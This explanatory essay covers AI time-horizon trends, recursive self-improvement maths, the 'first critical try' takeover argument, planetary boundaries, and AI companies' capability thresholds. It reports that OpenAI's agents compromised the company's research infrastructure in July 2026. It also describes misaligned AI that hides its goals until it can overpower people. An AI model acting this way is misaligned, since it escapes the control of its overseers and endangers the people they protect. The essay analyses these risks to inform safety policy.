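The trend in METR's time horizons is much more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large shifts the date on which models cross a given horizon by more than four months. For one model that Cotra discusses, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because few tasks in the old set were still hard enough to test the model.

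The choice of tasks matters even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate, and Naam thinks the gap is growing. Tasks that require judgement are harder still. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that METR asked models to design evaluations its staff could use, and the staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. But because METR graded the attempts instead of just counting passes, it could record that one model was now borderline, when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

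*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. Without one, people can establish that a new model did better, but not whether the improvement was large or small. This objection defeats many claims about steepness. It weakens claims about critical points less, because stretching the scale used to measure ability cannot create or remove a second resting state, or turn a process that slows down into one that runs away.

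### When AI does the AI research

The idea that AI could speed up its own development can be written as an equation with a critical value. Let S be software efficiency, the capability developers get from a fixed amount of computing power. Let I be cumulative research input, all the research done on the software so far. S grows in proportion to Iʳ, where r is the number of times S doubles each time I doubles.

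Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips.

1. To double S, the researchers must multiply I by 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling multiplies I by the same factor again, starting from a larger total. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last one.
3. Because S has doubled, the same chips now run twice as many AI researchers, and the work goes twice as fast.
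4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (first doubling = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 24.6 |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 11.8 |
| 1 | the same | 10 |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 8.7 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 |

Above r = 1, the process speeds up without limit. At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so fast that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about nine times the length of the first. No real process can do that, so r must eventually fall as researchers run out of improvements to find. Below r = 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. This makes r = 1 a critical point in the strict sense, because the process behaves differently in kind on either side of it and nobody chose where the boundary lies.

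This critical point is awkward to use in a warning, though, because r describes how research responds to effort, not a level of ability that a model might reach. Whether r is slightly above or below 1 also makes little difference at first. Even over ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the cases r = 0.95 and r = 1.05 do not differ much. Someone watching the first few doublings would have to detect changes of 3% or 4% in noisy data to tell them apart.

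*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that estimates of r from past progress put substantial probability on values above 1 in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It adds that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and recommends targeted experiments. The forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes 39% less time. The forecast gives a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. One reader of the forecast objected that half the inputs to one key estimate were guesses from five employees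 of AI companies, and feared that the formal presentation would hide this.

Limited computing power is the main reason to doubt that the loop would run as step 3 describes. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, twice as many researchers may get much less than twice as much done. Suppose that doubling S speeds up research by a factor of only 2ᵃ, with a below 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, and the critical value of r rises from 1 to 1/a. With a = 0.7, the critical value is 1.43, and a process with r = 1.2, which would otherwise accelerate, slows down, with each doubling taking about 10% longer than the last. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers both this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a model from scratch, and argues that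 possible workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

In November 2026, METR reported measurements from inside Anthropic. The company's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that this was not a controlled experiment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating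 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

Later that month METR published a small randomised pilot, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either an older or a newer Anthropic model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better causal evidence than the Anthropic figures, but the pilot covers a single task.

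In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, models that work through a task on their own, completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. In September, OpenAI had reported that people still set the research priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

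These figures show that AI is speeding up AI research, but not whether r is above or below 1. The first doubling in the pace of research would look the same whether r is 0.8 or 1.2, and only later doublings would reveal the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into stages in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He became much more confident about the supply of labour, but only a little more confident about what the effort yields. He thinks a twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing power is enough to refute economists who thought that scarce chips would cancel almost any gain in labour. But chips could still become the bottleneck later, and he concludes that it "still could go either way".

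To settle the question, a company would have to hold its computing power roughly constant, let AI do nearly all the research, and record whether each doubling of software efficiency took more or less time than the last. No company has done so. A much weaker claim would be enough to justify concern. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress never accelerates further, and he doubts that society could cope.

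### One critical try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers must solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, before they have an AI that could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky had earlier called this getting it right on the "first critical try". Engineers in other fields learn from crashed aircraft and collapsed bridges, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, failure with a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI would be irreversible because it would kill the people who were supposed to learn from it.

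The argument has four premises. Developers grow an AI by training it and do not understand the result well enough to choose its goals. At some level of ability, an AI with the wrong goals could defeat every human attempt to stop it. Developers can safely test alignment methods only on AIs below that level. And an AI above that level differs from those below it in ways that matter, especially because it has a real opportunity to win and may have behaved well earlier because it lacked one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve for repairs after launch.

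The critical point here is a change in the consequences of failure, so smooth growth in ability does not refute the claim. The premise about what carries over from tests is easier to dispute. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks the danger is real, complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky equivocates between saying that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try and saying that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can deliberately create deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in weaker models, study it and improve their methods before anything depends on those methods.

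A simple calculation shows how much turns on this. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned.

- If AI passes in a single generation from fully correctable to impossible to correct, the risk in that generation is 10%.
- Suppose instead that the change takes ten generations, and that a misaligned model escapes correction with a probability of 10% in the first, 20% in the second and so on up to 100%. If developers learn nothing along the way, the total risk is about 43%, because they run a partial risk nine times before the full one.
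- If they learn enough to halve the chance of misalignment with every generation, the total risk falls to about 4%.

Gradual change therefore helps only if developers learn from failures in weaker models how to prevent failures in stronger ones, and have enough time between generations to apply the lesson. The argument thus depends on r, because an accelerating process leaves less time for each correction. Similarly, the simulated Atlantic circulation stayed stable under slow warming but began to collapse under fast warming.

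Christiano expects gradual change because he thinks that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be making a lot of money with it. His test for gradual takeoff, proposed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling would be easy to notice, because it requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades.

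Yudkowsky has answered that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI from transforming the economy until very late, while a laboratory uses it to build something far stronger. He also points to human evolution, in which a moderate change from the brains of other apes led to spacecraft and nuclear weapons. The economic test is also limited as a guide to danger because it can confirm a sudden takeoff only after output has doubled within a single year, and humanity might not live that long if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. It can confirm a gradual takeoff as soon as a four-year doubling is complete, but that would not refute their argument, since four years of rapid growth could still end with an AI that nobody can correct.

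In a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the case for a single decisive try depends on a sudden leap in ability, which Yudkowsky and Soares no longer properly defend. Max Harms, a colleague of theirs, replied that the case does not depend on a leap, because even a slow climb has a first moment at which failure is final. Such a moment can exist without a leap, but the pessimism about reaching it safely does depend on how much the AIs before it differ from those after it. Some critics add that there may be no single try, because many AIs of similar strength would exist at once and people could use some of them to restrain the others. That helps only if the AIs do not share the same flaw, and they might share one because developers train them in similar ways.

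Present evidence is hard to apply, as a recent failure shows. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service on which it trained them, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. An optimist can count this as a failure that people noticed and corrected. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect such failures from AIs that are still too weak to resist correction, so the episode does little to decide between the two views (whether their theory makes any prediction that could is a separate question). Better evidence would come from a safety method that researchers fix in advance on weaker models and then apply unchanged to much stronger ones, including models that can tell when they are being tested. Repeated failures on the stronger models would strengthen the case for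 pessimism, while continued success across large gaps in ability would make the last gap look less uncertain, although nobody can test the final step in advance.

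## Setting a safety limit without a known critical point

Engineers who know the load at which a bridge fails can set its weight limit at some fraction of that load. People who want to limit human pressure on the Earth often don't know where the critical point is, or whether there is one, and may have to choose a limit anyway. The planetary boundaries framework, for example, sets limits on nine kinds of pressure, and scientists have argued since 2009 about whether those limits have a scientific basis.

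### The nine limits

Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009), in *Planetary Boundaries*, took as their reference the Holocene, the relatively stable period of about 10,000 years in which people developed farming and cities. They chose nine processes that help keep the Earth in that state and looked for a control variable for each. They used "threshold" in the narrower sense of a critical point. A planetary boundary is a safety limit, a "human-determined" value set at a safe distance from such a threshold or, where nobody knows of a global one, from a level they considered dangerous. They wrote that choosing this distance involves "normative judgments" about risk.

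Each threshold or dangerous level has a **zone of uncertainty**, the range in which it might lie. Rockström and colleagues set the limit at the lower end of this zone. Risk rises as the pressure moves through the zone and is high beyond the upper end.

| Process | 2009 limit (zone of uncertainty) | Main change in 2015 | Rating in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million (350–550) | Zone narrowed to 350–450 | High risk |
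| Biodiversity loss | 10 extinctions per million species a year (10–100) | Second measure added, for the abundance of species | High risk |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus | 35 million tonnes of nitrogen taken from the air a year (35 to about 49); a separate limit for phosphorus | Nitrogen limit raised to 62 million tonnes (62–82) | High risk |
| Chemical pollution | None | Renamed "novel entities", still no limit | High risk |
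| Ocean acidification | 80% of the preindustrial aragonite saturation (80–70%) | None | Increasing risk |
| Land use | 15% of ice-free land under crops (15–20%) | Replaced by 75% of original forest still standing (75–54%) | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater use | 4,000 km³ a year (4,000–6,000) | Limits for river basins added | Increasing risk |
| Ozone depletion | 5% loss (5–10%) | None | Within the limit |
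| Aerosols (airborne particles) | None | Limit for South Asia only | Within the limit globally |

Rockström and colleagues set each limit on the assumption that humanity stays within all the others. But they estimated that people had already crossed three of them, so the limits may be less cautious than they look.

Even a well-established threshold does not determine where the limit should be. Corals and many molluscs build with aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate that starts to dissolve when its saturation in seawater falls below 1. The preindustrial average was 3.44. Rockström and colleagues set the limit at 80% of that, about 2.75, because many organisms suffer long before their shells dissolve and because polar waters will reach 1 well before the average does. They called the value "subjective". They also described the Antarctic ozone hole as a textbook example of a crossed threshold,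 but set the ozone limit for the rest of the world, where they saw no clear threshold, because thinner ozone there would harm far more people.

### The carbon dioxide limit

The carbon dioxide limit has the clearest derivation of the nine.

1. The danger is that the large polar ice sheets eventually disappear.
2. Evidence from ancient climates suggests that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100.
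3. The zone of uncertainty therefore runs from 350 to 550 ppm.
4. Rockström and colleagues chose the lower end, 350 ppm. The air already contained 387 ppm.

The second step draws conclusions about a warming planet from a cooling one. In the two-valley model, a system that has changed state does not change back at the same pressure, and the same may be true of ice sheets. An existing ice sheet reflects sunlight and has a high, cold surface, so it may survive at a CO2 concentration that would prevent a new one from forming. Rockström and colleagues acknowledged this uncertainty. If the effect is large, 350 ppm is a more cautious limit than it appears from the zone.

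They also considered how far the climate would eventually warm. A standard approximation is

warming = s × log₂(C / 280)

where C is the concentration in ppm, 280 is roughly the preindustrial level, and s is the warming from a doubling. Climate models of the time put s at about 3 °C. One estimate that included slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice sheets, put it at about 6 °C.

| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Eventual warming if s = 3 °C | Eventual warming if s = 6 °C |
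|---|---|---|
| 350 (the limit) | 1.0 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 387 (level in 2009) | 1.4 °C | 2.8 °C |
| 426 (level in 2026) | 1.8 °C | 3.6 °C |
| 450 (central estimate for the ice sheets) | 2.1 °C | 4.1 °C |
| 550 (upper end of the 2009 zone) | 2.9 °C | 5.8 °C |

These are long-run figures for carbon dioxide alone, assuming its concentration stays at that level permanently. At 350 ppm, the warming is just below 2 °C even with the higher value of s.

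Societies that agree about the science can still set different limits because they accept different levels of risk, so this evidence does not require choosing the lower end of the zone. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 350 and 550 ppm. A society that accepts no chance of crossing it must stop at 350. One that accepts a 25% chance can go to 400, and one that accepts a 50% chance can go to 450.

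In 2015, *Planetary boundaries* by Steffen, Richardson and colleagues narrowed the zone to 350–450 ppm. The lower end did not change, so neither did the limit. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the narrower zone, the society that accepts a 25% chance of crossing it now has to stop at 375 ppm instead of 400, and the chance that 426 ppm is already past the threshold doubles from 38% to 76%.

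The climate limit has a second control variable, the extra energy that the planet absorbs compared with preindustrial times. Its limit is 1 watt per square metre, and its zone of uncertainty ends at 1.5. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), an interactive companion to the yearly assessment of the boundaries, gives current values of 426 ppm for carbon dioxide and 3.1 watts per square metre for energy. Carbon dioxide is still inside its zone of uncertainty, but energy is at about twice the upper end of its zone. Steffen and colleagues considered energy the more fundamental measure because it includes other greenhouse gases and aerosols, and the "high risk" rating makes sense only on that measure. Anyone who places one limit on two variables should state beforehand which one takes precedence if they give different results.

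### From three crossed limits to seven

Humanity had crossed three limits by 2009, those for climate, biodiversity and nitrogen. The count rose to four in 2015 and six in 2023, according to The Field Company's *Planetary Boundaries Explained*. Ocean acidification became the seventh in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025). The latest yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), *Planetary Health Check* (2026), again lists seven. All seven are getting worse, according to Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026).

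The count is not a reliable measure of how fast the planet is deteriorating, because none of the four additions since 2009 is a simple case of the same variable passing the same limit.

- Land use joined the list in 2015, when Steffen and colleagues stopped measuring cropland and started measuring forest. About 62% of the original forest was still standing, and the new minimum was 75%.
- Freshwater use was about 2,600 km³ a year in 2015, well inside the limit of 4,000. The 2023 revision, which Katherine Richardson led, replaced this total with the share of land where river flow or soil moisture departs from its preindustrial range. By that measure, humanity had crossed the limit.
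- Chemical pollution had no numerical limit in 2009 or 2015.
- Globaïa lists the latest aragonite saturation as 2.85. That is 83% of the 2009 baseline, which would satisfy the original limit of 80%. The verdict must therefore depend on a revised baseline or limit as well as on a more acidic ocean.

There were good reasons for such changes. Forests, for instance, affect the climate more directly than the area of cropland does. Not all of the revisions made matters look worse, since the nitrogen limit rose from 35 to 62 million tonnes. The pressure on the planet has grown, with carbon dioxide up by 39 ppm since the first paper, but the variables themselves are a much better measure of how fast it is growing than the number of crossed limits.

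### Limits on processes that have no global threshold

Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist (2012) published the first long critique of the planetary boundaries framework, *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, through the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research organisation in California. They argued that six of the framework's nine processes have no planetary threshold of their own: land use, biodiversity loss, nitrogen, freshwater use, aerosols and chemical pollution. A stricter limit on one of these would mean less damage, but the kind of damage would not change at any particular limit, so they called the choice of limit "an arbitrary exercise".

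Rockström and colleagues had already conceded most of the facts. In their own table, they listed a global threshold as unlikely for land use and unknown for nitrogen, aerosols and chemicals. Nordhaus and colleagues drew a different conclusion from these facts, that a process without a threshold has no boundary, but the same reasoning would rule out speed limits on roads. Without a threshold to justify a limit, its defenders do need to explain how much harm they are willing to accept and why.

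Nordhaus and colleagues also attacked the idea that the boundaries "exist irrespective of peoples' preferences". In the original sentence, that phrase describes the thresholds, not the boundaries. The misreading is understandable, because the same paper includes the question of what the "non-negotiable planetary preconditions" for humanity are.

Their objection about scale is stronger. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne has much the same effect wherever people emit it. Nitrogen does most of its damage near the fields where farmers spread it. Many African farmers would benefit from more fertiliser, and keeping it from them would not reduce water pollution on another continent. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues partly answered this objection. They stressed that the regional distribution is critical, and suggested that moving fertiliser from places with too much to places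 with too little might both increase harvests and reduce damage. A global total would not reflect that improvement, because moving fertiliser does not change the total.

Nordhaus and colleagues added that human welfare had risen for decades while most of the services that ecosystems provide declined. Fertiliser, irrigation and fossil fuels brought enormous benefits, and a sensible limit has to account for them. But past gains are weak evidence that more pressure on ecosystems would be safe, because the harm may lag behind the benefits. The benefits and harms also fall on different people. Downing, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from generations of sustainability concepts*, argue that the distribution of resources, opportunities and waste determines what is a safe space, and for whom.

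### The exchange over biodiversity

The most heated dispute was about the limit of 10 extinctions per million species a year. Steffen and colleagues explained in 2015 that they had started from the background rate over the past several million years, which was about 1. They did not know what rate would destabilise the Earth, so they added "a large uncertainty bound" and raised the limit to 10, keeping 1 as an aspiration.

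In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2017), Montoya, Donohue and Pimm called the limit on extinction rates undefined and arbitrary. A species dies out at a single moment, so an extinction rate means little until someone chooses a period over which to average it. Even with a period chosen, they saw no reason why the rate should matter to the whole planet. After Polynesians reached Hawaii about 1,500 years ago, they wiped out so many species that the global extinction rate for those decades would have been exceptional. The researchers asked why the loss of island species would cause a global collapse that is only now visible.

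They also thought the limit would do harm, because people who hear that some damage is safe, and don't see the planet collapsing, may conclude that they can carry on. The three called this a moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risk because one feels protected. By a rough calculation, a limit of 10 extinctions per million species a year would allow 2,000 extinctions a century among two million species. The background rate would account for 200 of these, and the other 1,800 fall within the framework's "safe operating space" for humanity.

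Montoya and colleagues had described the limit as a "purported tipping point". Johan Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen replied in November 2017, in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework*, that a boundary is not a tipping point and that they had never claimed a planetary tipping point for biodiversity. They had included biodiversity because living things help to regulate the climate, water and nutrients. The published papers support their reply. The 2009 paper lists biodiversity among the slow processes without a known planetary threshold, and the 2015 paper states that a boundary is "not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". The reply greatly weakens the Hawaiian example, because the absence of a global collapse can't refute a limit that was never a prediction of collapse, but it doesn't explain why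 the limit is 10.

On moral hazard, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen pointed out that their critics had praised the Aichi targets, international goals that included protecting 17% of the world's land. If people stop trying once they reach a target, they would stop at 17% too, and much sooner. This is a good reply to the claim that only planetary boundaries have this problem, but the general worry remains. They also thought it obvious that countries would not relax, and cited the ozone layer, where countries kept up their controls after ozone had returned to within its limit. However, the treaty responsible, the Montreal Protocol, phases out the chemicals that destroy ozone. Unlike a limit of 10 extinctions, it leaves no permitted amount for countries to use up.

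The critics also had little evidence of people doing damage up to a limit. Their practical example came from European forestry, where advisers recommended thinning forests and planting hardier trees to avoid a tipping point in timber production and other forest services. This endangered old trees and the species that live on them. But the advisers were protecting the wrong variable, which is a different mistake from doing damage up to a limit. The worry about gradual harm is better supported by the field results of Hillebrand and colleagues, in which large changes sometimes accompanied even very small pressures.

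In a formal letter to the journal, the defenders compared a tipping point to a cliff and a planetary boundary to "the fence near the cliff". The comparison suits carbon dioxide and the ice sheets, but the defenders had just denied claiming that biodiversity has a tipping point, so a biodiversity boundary needs some other justification.

In *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* (2018), Montoya, Donohue and Pimm replied that the fence gave no useful insight. They argued that the defenders had retreated from tipping points into speculation without scientific content. "Biodiversity loss" had become "biosphere integrity", a term they considered obscure. In a diagram, the extinction rate had been replaced by genetic diversity, which nobody can measure for the whole planet. They asked for terms, units and methods of measurement.

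In their last reply, *A doubly frustrating exchange*, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen referred their critics to a table in the 2015 paper, which gives the control variable, limit, zone and current value for each process that has them. For extinctions it gives a limit of 10, a zone of 10 to 100 and a current rate of 100 to 1,000. The critics' word "undefined" was therefore too strong, though the table gives no averaging period. The quality of the measures is a more serious problem. Steffen and colleagues described the extinction rate as an interim variable that scientists measure inaccurately and with a time lag. Their second measure compares the abundance of species with preindustrial levels. They set its limit at 90% and extended the zone down to 30% because they had so little evidence of how the Earth responds. Its current value covered only southern Africa. As of 2026, Globaïa still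 reports an extinction rate, now about 100, under the heading of genetic diversity.

The defenders' replies don't answer the charge that the limit of 10 is arbitrary, because none gives a reason to prefer 10 to 5 or 50. The choice doesn't affect the conclusion that species are dying out too fast, since a rate of 100 exceeds all three. But it would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much farmland to give up to lower the rate.

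A boundary without a tipping point can still have content, despite what the critics conclude, because it can express a judgement that a certain amount of gradual harm is too much. But its defenders can't give up the claim of a tipping point when challenged and then repeat it to the public. In 2025 the Stockholm Resilience Centre said that crossing seven boundaries means several life-supporting systems "risk crossing critical thresholds". That can be true even if biodiversity has no critical point, because losing forests and species may weaken the natural uptake of carbon and push the climate towards one. But each such link needs its own evidence.

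### What a limit has to declare

The limit for aerosols over South Asia got much less attention than the one for extinctions, but it is a better model because anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute. Its control variable is aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much sunlight the haze blocks. The natural background is about 0.15. Steffen and colleagues thought the monsoon would probably weaken substantially at around 0.50, so they set the limit at 0.25. The table compares this limit with those for carbon dioxide and extinctions.

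| What to declare | Carbon dioxide | Aerosols over South Asia | Extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variable | Concentration in the air | Aerosol optical depth | Extinctions per million species a year |
| The suspected danger | Loss of polar ice sheets, at 450 ppm give or take 100 | A much weaker monsoon, at about 0.50 | A less resilient biosphere, at no known rate |
| The margin | 100 ppm below the central estimate | 0.25 below the suspected danger | Impossible to calculate |
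| The values behind it | Accept only a very low chance of crossing the threshold | Take a precautionary approach | Take a precautionary approach; mass extinction is also wrong in itself |
| What would move the line | Evidence that ice sheets melt at a different concentration | Evidence that the monsoon weakens at a different level of haze | Evidence of how much harm different rates do |

Developers who set capability thresholds for AI are often in the situation shown in the last column. They can measure a score but have little evidence of where the danger begins. They can still set a limit, but they should admit that they do not know how large the safety margin is.

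The values behind a limit are the easiest part to leave out, because a published number looks scientific. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues described the proposal to keep warming below 2 °C as a mixture of projected damage, value judgements and political realism, and much the same is true of the later 1.5 °C target. One way to make the values visible is to publish the harm expected at the limit itself, such as the 1,800 additional extinctions a century in the example above. People would then be less likely to mistake "within the limit" for "harmless", and those burdened by a stricter limit could see what harm it is meant to reduce.

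Whoever sets a limit should also state in advance what evidence would raise or lower it. Otherwise critics will suspect that each revision was made to get a desired result. When a limit is set at the lower end of a zone of uncertainty, new evidence about the upper end changes the estimated risk but not the limit, as happened in the 2015 revision. A new control variable is harder to judge than a new number, because it can immediately turn a safe reading into a crossed limit. Researchers who switch variables can report the old one beside the new one for several years, so that readers can tell how much of the change comes from the planet and how much from the method of measurement.

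## Capability and compute thresholds in AI safety policies

AI companies began publishing rules for models with dangerous abilities in 2023. The rules rest on **capability thresholds**, levels of ability at which a developer's or government's policy requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted them. The companies have had trouble telling when a model has reached a threshold, and they have loosened some of their obligations.

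### Three company frameworks

The table lists one threshold each from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The wording of Google DeepMind's threshold comes from the September 2025 version.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI research that brings "double the rate of progress" | "Critical" cyber ability: attacks on many well-defended systems "without human intervention" | Help with major cyberattacks that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
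| Evidence | The overall pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI contributed much | Automated tests with preset scores, expert testing, then judgement | Early-warning tests, then a wider assessment |
| Margin | No number | Test results count as a lower bound on ability | An alert level below the threshold |
| Consequence | More security, monitoring and outside review; delay only in some competitive situations | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | A reviewed safety argument before release |

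Anthropic's threshold needs some unpacking. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so that the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Double the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is 81-fold growth. The company must also find it plausible that automated research caused much of the increase, and that the trend would lead to even more acceleration. (Models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost would cross the threshold too.)

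Anthropic writes that this threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". It has thus placed the threshold where it suspects a critical point, r = 1, at which research by AI starts to speed itself up. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and revised it in April and again in July 2026. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate inside Anthropic shows the difficulty. The estimate covers only clearly defined tasks, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Its interval is wide and includes 2, so an estimate of overall progress with the same interval wouldn't show this either.

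In the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, evaluators were supposed to give warning of a dangerous ability while a model still needed six times as much effective computing power to reach it. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, that margin lasts about ten months. At 81-fold growth it lasts about five, so a fixed margin gives less time when progress is faster. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough" to justify one. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin. Since then its staff have had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold without a rule for how far is enough.

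On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that its models had reached the threshold for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the policy that set this threshold. Under the earlier version, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far from the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with similarly capable models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

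Anthropic's stated reason is that if one company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That is a real problem. OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But a trigger that depends on competitors' actions is much weaker than one based on a model's capabilities. If every company adopts the same condition, each can wait for evidence from the others, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the condition applies.

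OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, where severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented route to such harm. In April 2025 OpenAI removed two lower levels, "Low" and "Medium", saying they had no practical function. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that they had helped readers see danger as a matter of degree rather than as simply present or absent. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in that revision, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

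Google DeepMind uses an alert level below the threshold as its safety margin. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert level for cyberattacks but, in the company's judgement, not the threshold itself. The company says it applies safeguards before models reach a threshold. In April 2026 it added another set of levels, called tracked capability levels. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new levels an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. The same could be said of the other two companies, whose executives make the final decision.

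### When a model reaches the line

In May 2025 Anthropic became the first of the three to act on a threshold for weapons, releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter security and with filters against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't concluded that the model had done so.

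Treating a threshold as crossed whenever a developer cannot rule it out is sensible if false alarms do less harm than missed dangers. But the rule becomes less useful as models get better and old tests stop being hard, because "cannot rule out" becomes the normal result. In three months of 2025, the scores of OpenAI's models on a standard hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and the company began to plan as though every new model could be High. Once every new model might have crossed a threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes between models, and attention moves to the next one up.

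OpenAI first treated a released model as High for cyber ability in February 2026. Six months later it was dealing with Critical.

- **7 August.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model in development. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.
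- **18 August.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the largest planned training run was on hold while smaller ones continued.
- **28 August.** The company restarted a large run that it had paused.
- **1 September.** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- **3 September.** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

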